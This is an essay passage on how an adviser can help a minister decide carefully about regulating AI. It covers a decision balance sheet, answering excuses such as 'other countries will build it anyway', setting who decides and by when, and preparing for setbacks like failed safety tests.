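The minister could then fill in a balance sheet for two or three of these options. If the sheet were about whether to regulate AI at all, she would mostly repeat her existing opinion. Under "what others would think", she might write that the finance minister would be furious, a kind of consideration that official papers rarely include. Judging by Krigel's smokers, she may favour doing nothing more after the exercise than before. An adviser who wants her to decide carefully has to accept that, so one who wants a particular law should probably use another method.

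The common excuses "other countries will build it anyway" and "the experts disagree" can both be true, so it would be a mistake to refute them as Reed and Janis refuted smokers' excuses. The adviser could instead ask the decision maker what follows if they are true. If other countries will go ahead, what has she done to find out whether they would accept a joint limit? If the experts disagree, which result would settle the matter for her, and who is trying to get it?

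Before the hour ends, they would agree on who will decide, by what date, and what event would move that date up. The person who decides needs legal authority and someone on staff who understands the tests. The minister would meet the adviser again two weeks later, with an outside expert who disagrees with him, before she announces anything.

He would finish with possible setbacks. A company may threaten to keep its product out of the country, the first round of tests may miss something serious, or an ally may refuse to join in. He would help her prepare a response to each, so that when the first test fails she doesn't conclude that testing was hopeless.
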